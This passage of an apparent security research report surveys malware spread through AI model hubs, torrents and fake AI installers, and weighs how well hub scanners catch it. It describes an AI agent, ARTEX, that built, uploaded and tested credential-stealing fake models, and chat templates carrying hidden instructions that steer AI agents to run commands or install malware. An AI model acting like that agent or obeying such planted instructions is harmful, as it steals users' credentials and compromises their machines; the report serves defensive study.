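JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX had built, uploaded and tested the malware in the 13 repositories that Hugging Face disabled on 24 November. *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* (Landymore, 2026) describes ARTEX as a tool that hackers use to break into company and government systems.

ThreatRoundup describes a case found by JFrog in which a new account published files labelled as a tuned version of Llama 3.2. The files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. The program was meant to collect passwords and access keys from any machine that loaded it and save them to a repository on Hugging Face. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent behind the account tested the program on its own machine and published its own secrets, including an access key for OpenAI's models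 and a database password.

The leaked data also included the agent's list of tasks and showed that it was running a phishing server. JFrog could tell that the agent was using GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, but could not identify the person directing it.

About five hours later, the same account, under a new name, uploaded a supposed Mistral model that again had no weights. This version searched for settings that seemed to belong to one particular system for running models, so the operator may have had a specific target. JFrog found no data from a real victim.

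The campaign was smaller than its 13 repositories suggest. Judging by their names, only two were fake models meant for other people. Nine were deliberately faulty uploads for testing how software would load them, and two were for storing stolen data.

### Game cheats on Hugging Face Spaces

Hugging Face has also been used for an older kind of lure, the fake game cheat. On 1 December 2026, JFrog reported 3,501 Spaces that advertised cheats, bots and similar tools for computer games. A Space is a Hugging Face page that normally hosts a demonstration of an AI model but can also be an ordinary web page. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026), these pages led to 1,559 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub.

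JFrog followed one of the lures, a supposed tool for the game Roblox, from start to finish. The Space pointed to GitHub, which sent visitors to a fake download page elsewhere. There they could paste a command into Windows or download a password-protected archive. The archive contained an infostealer that also collected login sessions for Roblox and the game store Steam.

This is close to the chain that Sophos reconstructed from crack sites five years earlier, except that the first page is on Hugging Face. The audiences also overlap, as some victims of the operation that Unit 42 traced had been searching for game cheats.

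The operators put more effort into looking trustworthy. The GitHub accounts had given one another about 340,000 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, or around 200 per repository. The download page carried a badge for a clean antivirus scan, with no scan report to support it. It also displayed a checksum that matched the file, which confirmed only that visitors had received the file the operators posted.

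The GitHub accounts were only weeks old, but most of the 175 Hugging Face accounts dated from 2025, and JFrog believes the operators had hijacked some of them. The Hugging Face accounts also held 201 model repositories, some with the same advertisements and others empty. In the newest wave, a new GitHub repository appeared about every half minute for 11 hours.

GitHub had already removed an earlier wave of about 500 repositories. Both companies were still investigating the new wave when JFrog published its report. JFrog had recovered only one kind of infostealer and had not matched it to a known family, so it is an inference that all 3,501 pages led to the same malware.

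### Popularity as a false sign of trust

The fake Privacy Filter and the game cheats both exploited people's tendency to trust whatever many others seem to have chosen, a habit they also have with pirated files. Berns and Jung found that the popularity count was easy to fake on BitTorrent too. On a model hub, faking a high count may help an attacker both by reassuring people who have found the model and by moving it up the lists where others will see it.

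Cornelißen advises users to ignore downloads and likes and instead consider who is behind an account, how long it has been active, and whether they can trace how the file was made. This would have helped against Mir2k, but it helps less against a hijacked account, which has a real history built by someone else. In the Privacy Filter case, the surest check was much simpler, because the model was OpenAI's and the account didn't belong to OpenAI.

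High download counts are not always fake, and a model with few downloads can still be malicious. There is no evidence that the smaller campaigns inflated their counts. Their operators relied on people searching for a particular kind of model and accepting an unfamiliar uploader.

### Why downloads are not victims

A download count says nothing about whether anyone ran the malware. In each of these campaigns, something else had to happen first.

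| Campaign | Downloads counted | What the attack still needed | Evidence of real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2, March | 108 | A program that opened the pickle without restrictions | None reported |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | About 244,000 | A user who started the script on Windows | None reported |
| Fake Qwen2, September and October | Over 32,000 | A user who had allowed the model's code to run | About $5,000 earned, and nine machines seen mining |
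| Mir2k, November | 1,946 | A user who ran the model's suggested command on Windows | None reported |
| timdedid, November | 482 | An agent that followed the hidden instruction and could run commands | None reported |

Some victims may have gone unreported, because people whose passwords are stolen seldom know which file was responsible, and those who do know may not tell a security company. The only campaign with direct signs of victims is the one in which the malware had to keep running on the machine. A miner has to stay in contact with other computers to earn money, so researchers can sometimes detect it from outside, whereas an infostealer can finish within minutes.

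The number of downloads can also exceed the number of users, because one person may download a model several times and an automated system may fetch it again whenever it starts. Security researchers add to the count when they collect samples. Düzgün therefore argues that the number of affected users cannot be higher than the number of downloads.

This is a sensible rule of thumb but not a strict limit. A company may download a model once and copy it to many computers through an internal store, which is why Cornelißen recommends searching those stores as well. Copies on other sites, like the one on Ollama, are counted separately. For the campaigns described here, these extra copies probably matter much less than the downloads that never led to an infection.

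The conversion rate could in principle be estimated from a mining campaign's earnings. Dividing those earnings, say $5,000, by the amount an infected server earns per day would give the total number of days that infected servers spent mining. Nobody has published the daily figure for these victims. Even with that figure, one machine that mined for 100 days would look the same as 100 machines that each mined for one day before being cleaned.

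### How the cases compare with cracked software

Only some of the cases used a lure that was paid for, withheld or forbidden, as the cracked-software precedent suggests. Both GGUF campaigns offered uncensored models, and the people behind the fake Privacy Filter had earlier tried an uncensored model and an imitation of a paid one. Game cheats, which game companies forbid, also fit. But the other main lures were Privacy Filter, Qwen2, Llama and Mistral, and users could have got the real models from their makers.

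The two campaigns with by far the most counted downloads show the result that was supposed to count against the expectation. People who look for a crack know that they are dealing with strangers, but someone who downloads a fake Qwen2 may believe that it comes from the maker, or may not think about the uploader at all. The fake copies of free chat programs that Shin and colleagues found on KaZaA are a better precedent for these cases.

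The cases agree better with the expectation that redistributors, rather than original authors, add the malware. None of the reports blames OpenAI, Alibaba or any other developer whose model served as bait. But most of the culprits did not redistribute a model. The fake Qwen2 from March, the most downloaded fake from the autumn and both of the agent's models contained no weights. Only the GGUF campaigns clearly resemble a crack with malware added, because users received a working model with something extra.

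None of these cases involved malware entering partway along a chain of reputable intermediaries. The uploaders published the malicious files themselves, from accounts they had opened or perhaps hijacked. This is somewhat reassuring for users of established repackagers such as lmstudio-community, but a handful of cases cannot rule out a future break-in at a repackager.

By page count, the game-cheat campaign supplied far more of the malware than all the others combined. But there were at least half a dozen campaigns with no reported connection between them, and most had only a few malicious models each. That looks more like many small operators than like the shared services behind crack sites. The main hint of a larger organisation is the possible link between the fake Privacy Filter and the npm attack. None of the reports describes a pay-per-install network that delivers its customers' malware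 through models.

The hub cases resemble cracked software most closely in their payloads. The fake Privacy Filter, the autumn Qwen2 campaign, the Mir2k models and the game cheats all carried infostealers or miners, as cracks do. The purpose of the March reverse shell and the timdedid script is unknown. The agent's malware also stole credentials, but it targeted those of servers that run models, and its second version seemed to be looking for a particular system. Such a specific target would be unusual for a distributor of cracks, who infects anyone who downloads them.

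None of these campaigns used a weight backdoor. This fits the expectation that criminals prefer ordinary malware, but the evidence is weak. The investigators were looking for suspicious code, files and network connections, and a backdoor in the weights would have left none of these.

### Why case reports cannot give a rate

Most of these cases date from the second half of 2026, which could mean that attacks are becoming more common, but could equally mean that more people are looking for them. Düzgün's scan found two campaigns in one day, and without it the public might never have heard of either.

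Several discoveries also depended on unusual mistakes. One attacker left backup files in a test account, and an AI agent published its own passwords. The operator of the fake Privacy Filter pushed it to the top of the trending list, where a security company was likely to notice it. A careful attacker with one plausible model and a few hundred downloads would be much less likely to appear in a report. The published cases therefore overrepresent careless or conspicuous attackers.

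Security companies also choose which cases to publish, and a fake OpenAI model with 244,000 downloads gets more attention than an obscure one with 108. News sites then repeat the largest cases, so a reader may see the same campaign a dozen times. Even a complete list of malicious models would not give a rate without a count of comparable models or downloads.

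## Case reports from torrents, mirrors and unofficial installers

Reports of malware from torrents, mirrors and download sites are patchier than those from the hubs, because no single owner keeps track of what people share there. They also tend to mix up three things: models with malware in their files, infected copies of programs that run models, and malware that only uses an AI product's name. Only the first is direct evidence about the danger of downloading a stranger's model.

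### Two leaked models

Leaked models are the closest thing in AI to pirated software, because their makers are trying to keep them from the public. The two best-documented leaks are of NovelAI's image generator in October 2022 and Meta's LLaMA language models in March 2023.

NovelAI, a paid service that generates stories and images, had offered image generation for only a few days when its code and model leaked. Anlatan, the company that runs it, later complained to GitHub about a user whose repository contained links to the leaked software and a copy of the company's server code. Anlatan had caught the same user sharing its model once before. The repository's name included "lowvram", which suggests an edition for graphics cards with little memory, similar to the smaller versions of pirated games that repackagers make.

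This leak would have been an excellent way to spread malware. People normally had to pay to use the model, it was small enough to run on a home computer, and it circulated in the risky pickle format. Yet no published report identifies an infected copy. SurpassHR posted one copy, a 4.27-gigabyte pickle, on Hugging Face in *ModelBackup*. Hugging Face labels it safe, and it imports only five functions and data types, all of which ordinary weights need. This is good evidence that this copy is clean, but it doesn't show whether copies shared elsewhere were.

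HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Threat Roundup* describes two infected pickle model files, submitted as malware samples, that opened a reverse shell. The first was submitted on 17 November 2022, six weeks after the NovelAI leak. It was probably a test, because its shell connected back to the machine it was running on, which would gain an attacker nothing. Samples like these do not show whether or where the files had circulated.

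Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, machine learning engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked model with Meta's official one and found that they matched.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, made a second check by accident, which he described in *llama-dl* under the name shawwn. He grew impatient with the torrent and looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. Presser used it to download all 219 gigabytes directly from Meta and then opened the torrent. His torrent program checked Meta's files and accepted them as a complete copy of the torrent, so the leaker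 had not altered the torrent's files.

Both checks concerned the original torrent, and CyberScoop reported that several torrents were soon circulating. Meta disabled the link within hours, so Presser copied the weights to his own storage and published a script that downloaded them from there. The weights were genuine, but getting them this way meant running a stranger's code, which Presser told readers was generally a bad idea. He staked his reputation on the script and linked to a fixed version of it, so that anyone who hijacked his account could not change what people ran.

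### How users checked their files

Users could test other copies of LLaMA with hashes, short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. In March 2023, llama.cpp had a list of them, which its developers restored in *Revert "Delete SHA256SUMS for now" (#429)*. To avoid bug reports caused by incorrect files, they asked users to check both the original files and any converted copies before reporting a problem. The same check would reveal tampering, although a match proves only that the user has the same file as the volunteers who made the list. The developers later deleted the list in *readme : modernize (#5379)*, when they updated their instructions for Llama 2.

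People who used image models worried more about pickle. Towards AI noted that AUTOMATIC1111, a popular image generator, had a built-in safety check, while DiffusionBee, a similar program for Macs, had none. In January 2023, the user yonosoy wrote in *Report* that Microsoft Defender had identified an image model on Hugging Face as a Windows trojan. yonosoy suspected a false alarm because Defender had flagged other models before, but a separate pickle scanner had stopped with an error. The model's maker responded by converting the model to safetensors.

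Users of cracks face the same uncertainty about warnings, but have no equivalent remedy, because a crack has to contain code.

### Later leaks

Reports of later leaks do not always mean that weights are in circulation. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who gained unauthorised access to the model, reportedly by guessing its location. They did not release its weights, so there was no file to infect.

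The leak of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a more useful comparison. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 513,000 lines of the tool's source code. People copied the code to GitHub within hours, and attackers began offering malware as "unlocked" versions of the tool, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026). TrendAI's *Weaponizing Trust* found that within 24 hours of the leak, fake repositories were delivering Vidar, an infostealer, and GhostSocks, which relays other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer. By 7 April, researchers had confirmed 533 downloads of the malware from one of these repositories, according to *Weaponizing Trust Signals*.

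The people behind the fakes had been running the operation since February, and were not AI specialists who had waited for such a leak. They had already imitated more than 25 software brands, so they only had to change the bait. The crack trade works the same way, and as the precedent suggests, the lure was something its maker had withheld. But Claude Code is a program, and people who want it expect to run what they download. Criminals exploited its leak within a day, whereas no infected copy of LLaMA has been publicly reported more than three years after that model leaked.

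### Extensions and programs that run models

Image-generation programs often accept extensions written by volunteers. An extension is ordinary code, so whoever controls it can attack its users without altering a model.

ComfyUI is a popular interface for the open image generator Stable Diffusion. The extension ComfyUI_LLMVISION let users connect ComfyUI to the language models GPT-4 and Claude 3. In June 2024, a group called NullBulge used the extension to attack people who installed it. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub*, the group left a message on the extension's page mocking the extension's author for using a "weakly secured account". If the message was true, victims got the malware from the author's own page, not a copy.

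NullBulge presented itself as a protest movement against AI. SentinelOne's *NullBulge* treats this as a disguise and reports that the group also used customised versions of the LockBit ransomware. The group targeted the supply chain of AI tools in May and June 2024 through GitHub, Reddit and Hugging Face. It singled out users of AI tools, whereas distributors of infected cracks target anyone who downloads them.

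Comfy's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* reports that a user called lonemilk published two malicious extensions for enlarging images on ComfyUI's official extension registry. People downloaded them 790 times before an automatic scanner flagged them and the registry's staff banned them, four days after the first upload. The post mortem's timeline dates this to October 2025, but its summary gives the year as 2024. A reader commented that one of the banned extensions still appeared to be available through ComfyUI's extension manager, so the ban may not have reached every user at once.

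In other attacks, the attacker installs the malware directly, so avoiding unofficial downloads would not protect the victim. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes attackers who searched for ComfyUI servers that were open to the internet without a password and installed malicious extensions on them. Censys could see more than 1,000 exposed servers, though not all of them were necessarily infected.

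Attackers have also compromised the software that such programs depend on. People who installed a test version of PyTorch over Christmas 2022 received malware that copied system information, including any access keys stored in the computer's settings, according to Sophos' *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year*. Like the ComfyUI registry case, this attack reached people through the normal source. These cases fit poorly with the expectation that infections are more common in redistributed copies, though a few well-known incidents cannot show which source is riskier overall.

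Secondary model registries provide less evidence. The clearest case is the copy of a malicious GGUF model that Cornelißen found on Ollama after Hugging Face had disabled the original. The model's own files carried the attack, and a user who had heard about the takedown might well have assumed the danger was over.

### Fake installers

Many more reports concern malware that uses an AI product's name but has no connection with any model. *Text-to-Malware* (Ion, Joven and Gupta, 2025) describes a campaign that the security company Mandiant had been investigating since November 2024. Advertisements on social media led people to websites that claimed to generate videos from a text prompt. The sites delivered infostealers and backdoors (here, programs that give an attacker continuing access to a computer).

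The largest set of files comes from McAfee, an antivirus company. Tyagi reports in *AI Wrote This Malware* that the company observed 443 malicious archives in January 2026. Some posed as AI image generators or voice changers, and one was called DeepSeek.zip. Others posed as game cheats, drivers, VPNs, ransomware recovery tools, and infostealers for would-be criminals. McAfee gives no breakdown by type, so the fake AI tools are an unknown share of the 443.

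The figure also overstates the number of separate threats. The archives circulated under more than 1,700 names but contained only 48 variants of one malicious file. Tyagi sorted these into 17 chains of infection, which had separate servers but similar cryptocurrency wallets, so a single group may have been behind all of them. Sophos had found the same pattern among supposed cracks in 2021.

The archive that Tyagi examined in detail was supposedly an add-on for the game Grand Theft Auto V. It contained a clean program and a malicious library, a file of code that the program loaded when it started. The user saw a message about missing components and went to a website that supplied unrelated software. Meanwhile, the library fetched a script that set Microsoft's antivirus software to ignore a folder and then put two cryptocurrency miners there, one for the processor and one for the graphics card.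 Nothing in the report suggests that DeepSeek.zip contained a model.

Most of the archives led to miners, and a few to infostealers. Seven Bitcoin wallets linked to the campaign had received about $11,500 in total. Tyagi thinks the real income was higher, because most of the mining was for currencies outsiders cannot trace.

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* is more useful for comparing types of attack because it starts from incidents on customers' computers. Sophos reviewed 86 cases from July 2025 to June 2026 that its analysts had tagged as AI-related, confirmed 34 as real attacks of this kind, and added four from other investigations. Of these 38, 30 involved imitations of AI software, and 26 used Claude's name. A typical victim searched for an AI programming tool, clicked a malicious advertisement, and followed polished installation instructions that ended with pasting a command into the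 computer.

Two further cases involved poisoned software packages. One was a version of LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, and the other was an add-on for Claude. Sophos reports no case of an infected model.

Fake AI products also reach official stores. Four Sophos customers installed a browser extension that imitated the AI search engine Perplexity and sent their searches through the attacker's servers. The extension came from Google's Chrome Web Store, where it had 10,000 users and a 4.7-star rating.

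### Which kind is most common

| Where the malware was | Cases outside the main hubs | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's own files | The copy on Ollama; HiddenLayer's samples, whose origin is unknown | 173 downloads on Ollama |
| In a program or extension that runs models | PyTorch in 2022; ComfyUI extensions in 2024 and 2025 | 790 downloads of the two extensions that Comfy banned |
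| In a file that only borrowed an AI product's name | Fake video generators, Claude installers and leaked code | 30 of the 38 cases that Sophos reviewed |

Most publicly reported cases involve malware that uses an AI product's name. This is to be expected from the history of cracked software, because malware distributors are paid for each installation. These cases show that demand for AI attracts ordinary criminals, but they are not evidence that the models people share are infected.

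### Why there are so few reports of infected weights

One possible explanation is that infected weights are rare outside the hubs. Large files can be expensive to distribute. In an interview about the LLaMA leak, shawwn said that most hosting companies charge for every gigabyte downloaded, so a popular model can cost its distributor thousands of dollars. A copy of a well-known model is also easy to compare with the original, as Di Ferrante and Presser did.

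Neither obstacle would stop a determined attacker. Presser avoided the fees by using a storage service that did not charge them, and with BitTorrent the downloaders supply most of the bandwidth. An attacker does not have to supply the weights, and several of the fakes on Hugging Face did not include them. Hashes do not help with a new fine-tune, because there is no original to compare it with.

The size of the audience may matter more. The Verge pointed out that LLaMA needed technical skill and expensive hardware, so it would have been a poor way to reach thousands of ordinary victims. Most people who want an open model can now get it from a hub. LlamaTor, a project for sharing models by BitTorrent, had only 60 stars on GitHub and had not been updated since January 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. One project is weak evidence about torrents in general, but it doesn't suggest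 a large audience for attackers. NovelAI's model is harder to explain this way, since it was much smaller and obviously appealed to people who didn't want to pay.

The other explanation is that cases have gone unreported, because no team has surveyed these channels and victims may not know where an infection came from. Sophos' review only partly rules this out. The company monitors what programs do on a computer, wherever the files came from, so it could have caught malware that arrived in a torrent. Its detection is sensitive enough to flag harmless AI development tools, which made up 25 of the 86 tagged cases. But its customers are organisations that pay for monitoring, and people probably load leaked image models mostly at home.

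A fairly small study could test whether model torrents are infected as often as program torrents. Berns and Jung found malware in 18.5 per cent of the small program torrents they scanned. If a share *p* of model torrents is infected, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no infected ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If model torrents were infected at the rate Berns and Jung found, a random sample of 15 would be clean less than 5 per cent of the time, so a clean sample of that size would be good evidence that they are safer.

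Showing that torrents are as safe as a hub would be far harder. To rule out the highest rate found on Hugging Face, 39 per 100,000, with the same confidence, researchers would need to check about 7,700 files and find them all clean. If each file were the size of NovelAI's model, they would total roughly 33 terabytes.

Such a study would have to include fine-tunes and little-known uploads as well as famous models that anyone can check against a hash. It would also need to run any scripts and installers bundled with the weights in an isolated environment, because a clean checkpoint can come with a malicious program. Old torrents would be especially useful because their hashes fix their contents. If people are still sharing the copies of NovelAI's model that circulated in 2022, researchers can examine exactly what users received then.

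Antivirus companies could also search their records for malware that started just after a program opened a model file. If they found many such cases and traced the files to torrents or mirrors, the shortage of reports would be due to too little searching. If they found almost none among home users who run image generators, infected weights would probably be rare. Criminals would have reason to avoid them, since a fake installer is easier to make and works on people who don't know what a model checkpoint is.

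## Tests of hub scanning and its record in practice

Hugging Face scans the files that users upload and shows the results on the model's page, whereas someone who gets a model from a torrent has to check it for malware themselves. But Hugging Face's scanners did not flag malicious models from three separate operations in 2026, and most of their warnings about pickle files have probably been false.

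### What Hugging Face scans

The most general check is an ordinary antivirus scan. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the site scans every file at each commit (a saved set of changes to a repository) with ClamAV, which Kalafut and colleagues also used on Limewire. ClamAV looks for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, now scans every public file on the hub with an updated version that can also detect risks in two common pickle-based file types. Hugging Face's guide to pickle still describes ClamAV as unable to detect pickle attacks, but that passage is probably out of date.

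"Every file" may be an exaggeration. In a forum post titled *ClamAV*, a user pointed out that ClamAV cannot scan files larger than 2 gigabytes and asked how Hugging Face scanned larger ones. By late November 2026, according to Cornelißen, the site's documentation limited the malware scan to files under that size. Many weights files are larger, including the leaked NovelAI model, which is small by today's standards but takes up more than 4 gigabytes.

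Hugging Face's second check applies only to pickle files. The scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and lists the functions they would import. Hugging Face displays this list beside the file and highlights any import that looks suspicious. It warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions only as well as it can. The check is fast and safe to run, but it classifies functions by name, regardless of what the file does with them.

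Two partner companies also scan models, with different policies. Protect AI's Guardian flags any model that can run its uploader's code, whatever the code is for. It covers the files in public repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI. JFrog's scanner extracts the code and tries to work out what it would do. The *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog explains that it does this because code inside weights files is not always malicious.

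VirusTotal (2025) has also connected its analysis to the hub. It has many antivirus engines and was adding support for tools made for models, including picklescan, an import checker that Hugging Face built with Microsoft. Its Code Insight tool uses a language model to explain what code does. HiddenLayer analyzed repositories connected with an intrusion at Hugging Face and noted that Hugging Face had uploaded all the files in them to VirusTotal, where subscribers could still get them. If Hugging Face does this routinely, researchers could use the copies to study malicious models that it has since removed and that the surveys of the hub could not count.

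Less is known about other hubs. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented scanning by ModelScope, and Ollama was still offering a copy of one of the malicious GGUF models after Hugging Face had disabled the original. A torrent program checks only that a file matches the one the torrent's creator shared. Scanning for malware is left to the user, who can run picklescan or a similar free tool before opening the file.

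### What a verdict means

"No issue" means a scanner finished without matching any of its rules, so the file could still contain an attack that those rules don't cover. "Queued" means the scan has not happened yet. A file with no badge may be waiting for a scan, or its scan may have failed. Hugging Face says the wait is usually no more than a few minutes, but users can download the file in the meantime.

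If a scanner finds a file unsafe, Hugging Face warns users and advises the owner to remove it. Once the file is removed, the repository appears as safe again. The documentation does not mention an automatic block, and it links to a demonstration repository where the flagged files are still online. Hugging Face does disable malicious repositories, but in most of the 2026 campaigns it acted after outside researchers had reported them.

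Companies can pay for stricter protection. Protect AI offers automatic blocking to Guardian customers, and JFrog sells a proxy server that sits between a company and the hub and blocks downloads of models flagged as high-risk. Other users have to notice the warning on the model's web page and decide for themselves. Someone whose software fetches the model by name may never see that page.

The table shows which methods can detect each kind of attack. VirusTotal's engines belong in the antivirus column.

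| Route | Antivirus signatures | Pickle import check | Protect AI and JFrog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware | Yes, if the file is not too large | No | Only when a model's code would run it |
| Unsafe pickle imports | Some, since Cisco's update | Yes | Yes |
| Malicious Python files | Only known malware | No | Limited, because they mainly inspect model files |
| Chat templates | No | No | Possibly, if the template tries to run code |
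| Extra bytes after the weights | Only a recognisable program | No | No published detection |
| External scripts | A known script, but not what it downloads later | No | Limited |
| Weight backdoors | No | No | No |

The gaps in the last column follow from what the partner scanners look for. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* lists nine types of model file, including GGUF, but no Python scripts. The scanner searches these files for code that runs while the model is loading. A chat template that only adds an instruction to the conversation contains no such code, even if the instruction is to install malware.

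Scripts that download malware from elsewhere are hard for any hub to judge. The fake Privacy Filter used such a script, and HiddenLayer found it only after it had become one of the site's most popular models. A scan of the repository could examine the script but not the infostealer, which was on another server.

Both partner scanners look for one type of backdoor, called architectural, in which the hidden behaviour is built into the model's sequence of calculations. Some file formats describe that sequence, so a scanner can check it for odd steps. This check cannot find a behaviour that exists only in the trained numbers, because that behaviour adds no steps to the sequence.

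### Malicious models that the scanners missed

The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 should have been easy for scanners to detect, because its attack command was in plain text in a 10-kilobyte file. On 30 March, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* recorded each scanner's status as either "No issue" or "Queued". The uploader had last changed the repository on 28 March, so at least one scan had apparently been waiting for more than a day.

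According to the same report, PyTorch could open the file but the scanners could not read it properly. If so, the "No issue" verdict was misleading, because the scanners had no grounds for passing the file. A label such as "could not be examined" would have given users a reason for caution.

ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus and pickle scanners also raised no alert on the malicious GGUF models of November 2026 while the files were online. The pickle scanners had nothing to examine, because GGUF does not use pickle. The antivirus result is harder to explain, because two of the five models contained a complete Windows trojan.

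In one of those two, the trojan was compressed, which Düzgün says removed the patterns that antivirus programs recognise. In the other, the trojan was uncompressed, but the model had nine billion weights. Even heavily compressed, to two bits per weight, the file would take up 2.25 gigabytes. If the 2-gigabyte limit that Cornelißen reports applied, ClamAV would not have scanned it.

The other half of the attack was in the chat templates, which were readable text, but the scanners did not check them for hidden instructions. Hugging Face could add a check like Düzgün's, although it would have to distinguish malicious instructions from the ordinary ones that many templates contain.

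The third miss was the second model built by the ARTEX agent. ThreatRoundup reports that it had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. The agent's first model had included two malicious pickle files, but the second contained nothing a pickle scanner could detect. Hugging Face disabled the second model the same day.

These cases do not show how often the scanners miss malware. Reports seldom cover files that a scanner flags within minutes, so misses are overrepresented. Hugging Face could resolve this by publishing how many of the repositories it disabled for malware had already carried a warning. Laboratory studies have shown that a determined attacker can get malicious models past commonly used scanners.

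### Why most warnings are false

JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of a pickle scan and judged more than 96 per cent of the warnings false. A common cause was getattr, the Python function for which Zhao and colleagues had found no malicious use. One flagged file had a name stating that it was benign and that any detection was a false positive, and JFrog concluded that this was correct.

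A scanner does not have to be bad to produce such a result. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes a tool that accepts only imports on a list of safe ones and flags everything else, so it can catch an attack that uses an unfamiliar function. On its makers' own test files, it caught every malicious file and correctly cleared 99 per cent of the safe ones. Suppose it performed as well on the hub, where Digregorio and colleagues found about 29 malicious files per 100,000 PyTorch and Keras files. The share of warnings that were genuine would be:

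genuine share = *rd* / (*rd* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

Here *r* is the share of files that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious files that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of safe files that it wrongly flags. With *r* = 0.00029, *d* = 1 and *f* = 0.01, the result is about 0.028. In every 100,000 files, the scanner would catch all 29 malicious ones but also flag about 1,000 safe ones, so 97 per cent of its warnings would be false. For half of its warnings to be genuine, it could wrongly flag only about 29 safe files in 100,000, or 0.03 per cent.

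JFrog's figure is therefore plausible, but the company was judging its competitors' warnings while launching its own scanner. In its announcement, JFrog also claims that its scanner eliminates 96 per cent of the existing false positives. This is the same figure it gives for the share of warnings that are false, but the two quantities are different and need not be equal.

Whether a warning is a false alarm also depends on the scanner's rule. Protect AI aims to flag any code that could run, so a warning about harmless code is correct under that rule.

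Hugging Face had also marked more than 28,000 models as merely "suspicious". JFrog found that one of them was a legitimate model with three million downloads a month, and argues that so many warnings lead people to ignore the label. This is probably true, but JFrog did not observe any users. The download figure does not prove it, because many of the downloads may come from automated systems, which would not have seen the warning.

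JFrog also reported threats that the hub's scanners had missed. One model marked safe fetched a second, malicious model when opened. Another was marked only as suspicious, although it contained a command that opened the Windows calculator. Opening the calculator is harmless, but it shows that a harmful command would also run. JFrog counts this model as a missed threat. Digregorio and colleagues would probably have called it harmless, since they reclassified models that did little more than display a message.

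Because the scanners apply such different standards, their results are bound to differ. JFrog warns its customers that Hugging Face can mark a model as dangerous when JFrog does not, and vice versa. In Protect AI's earlier count, Hugging Face's checks did not flag about 40 per cent of the models that Protect AI flagged. That figure also measures disagreement rather than error, because nobody had established which of those models were malicious.

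### Limewire's filter and a rule about file size

People who download cracks have long dealt with both false alarms and missed malware. Limewire hid search results it classed as suspicious, using three tests that Kalafut and colleagues checked against ClamAV's scan results. The first test checked whether a file's name matched the search, and it caught 3.5 per cent of malicious responses. The second checked whether the file's type matched the type the user had asked for, and it caught 3 per cent. The third looked for one worm and flagged only 22 responses, all for a file in which ClamAV found no malware. Together, the tests caught about 6 per cent of malicious responses.

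The team then tested a rule that blocked any file with exactly the same size as a common piece of malware. It would have caught more than 99 per cent of the malicious responses on Limewire. Only 0.1 per cent of the responses that matched the size of the main trojan, VB-100, were clean.

The rule worked because few pieces of malware were circulating and nearly all copies of each were the same size. The paper's counts imply that blocking just two sizes, one for VB-100 and one for the worm Alcan.D, would have removed about 98.4 per cent of the malicious responses. But the researchers chose the sizes from the same data on which they tested the rule, and they needed ClamAV to identify the malware first. The rule was therefore an easy way to block known malware but would have done nothing about a new trojan. It could also block clean files on another network. On OpenFT, 25 of the 29 responses that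 matched the size of one worm were clean.

A hub could block known malicious files more precisely by their hashes. This would stop repeat uploads of the same file, and it could have caught the copy on Ollama. It would achieve much less than the size rule did on Limewire, because no two pieces of malware dominate Hugging Face in the same way. Most known campaigns used a few files of their own.

File size may be more useful on a hub for checking whether a model is what it claims to be. The fake Qwen2 file from March was around 30,000 times too small for the network its configuration described. An automatic comparison of file size and configuration could have flagged it without recognising any malware. The same test might have caught other fakes without weights, including the agent's, but it would not have caught the November GGUF files, which contained working models. It would also need to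 avoid flagging the many harmless repositories that contain no weights.

Unlike an antivirus program on the computer of someone who downloads cracked software, Hugging Face can examine a file before most users receive it and can remove a malicious one for everybody at once.

### Safer formats and default settings

Using safetensors protects people from malicious pickle files even if a scanner would miss them. Hugging Face, in advice published with the security company Wiz, recommends the format and advises against using pickle files in production. Safetensors would have prevented the attack by the fake Qwen2 model in March, which needed a pickle file, but would not have stopped the script in the fake Privacy Filter or a malicious chat template.

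Hugging Face's older guide to pickle also suggests loading weights from files made for TensorFlow or Flax, two other machine-learning frameworks, because pickle attacks do not affect them. But JFrog lists several TensorFlow formats that can run code, and Hugging Face's pages about its partner scanners mention the same danger. The advice makes sense only for copying weights into a model that the user's own library has built.

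Safe defaults protect even users who have never heard of an attack. The first model that the ARTEX agent published carried three attacks: Python code, pickle files and a chat template written to break out of its restricted environment. According to ThreatRoundup, the Python code needed the user to turn on trust_remote_code, PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickles, and Transformers blocks the template. Someone using up-to-date versions of PyTorch and Transformers with the default settings would therefore have been safe. Some servers that run models for other programs process templates outside a restricted environment and would still have been vulnerable.

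For GGUF files, Düzgün has published a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks templates, removes leftover bytes and rebuilds the file with the same weights. Cornelißen had not tested the tool, which was two days old when he wrote. He advises people to read its code before running it in isolation, since a stranger's security tool requires as much trust as a stranger's model. A clean result would not make an unknown uploader trustworthy.

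### What a signature proves

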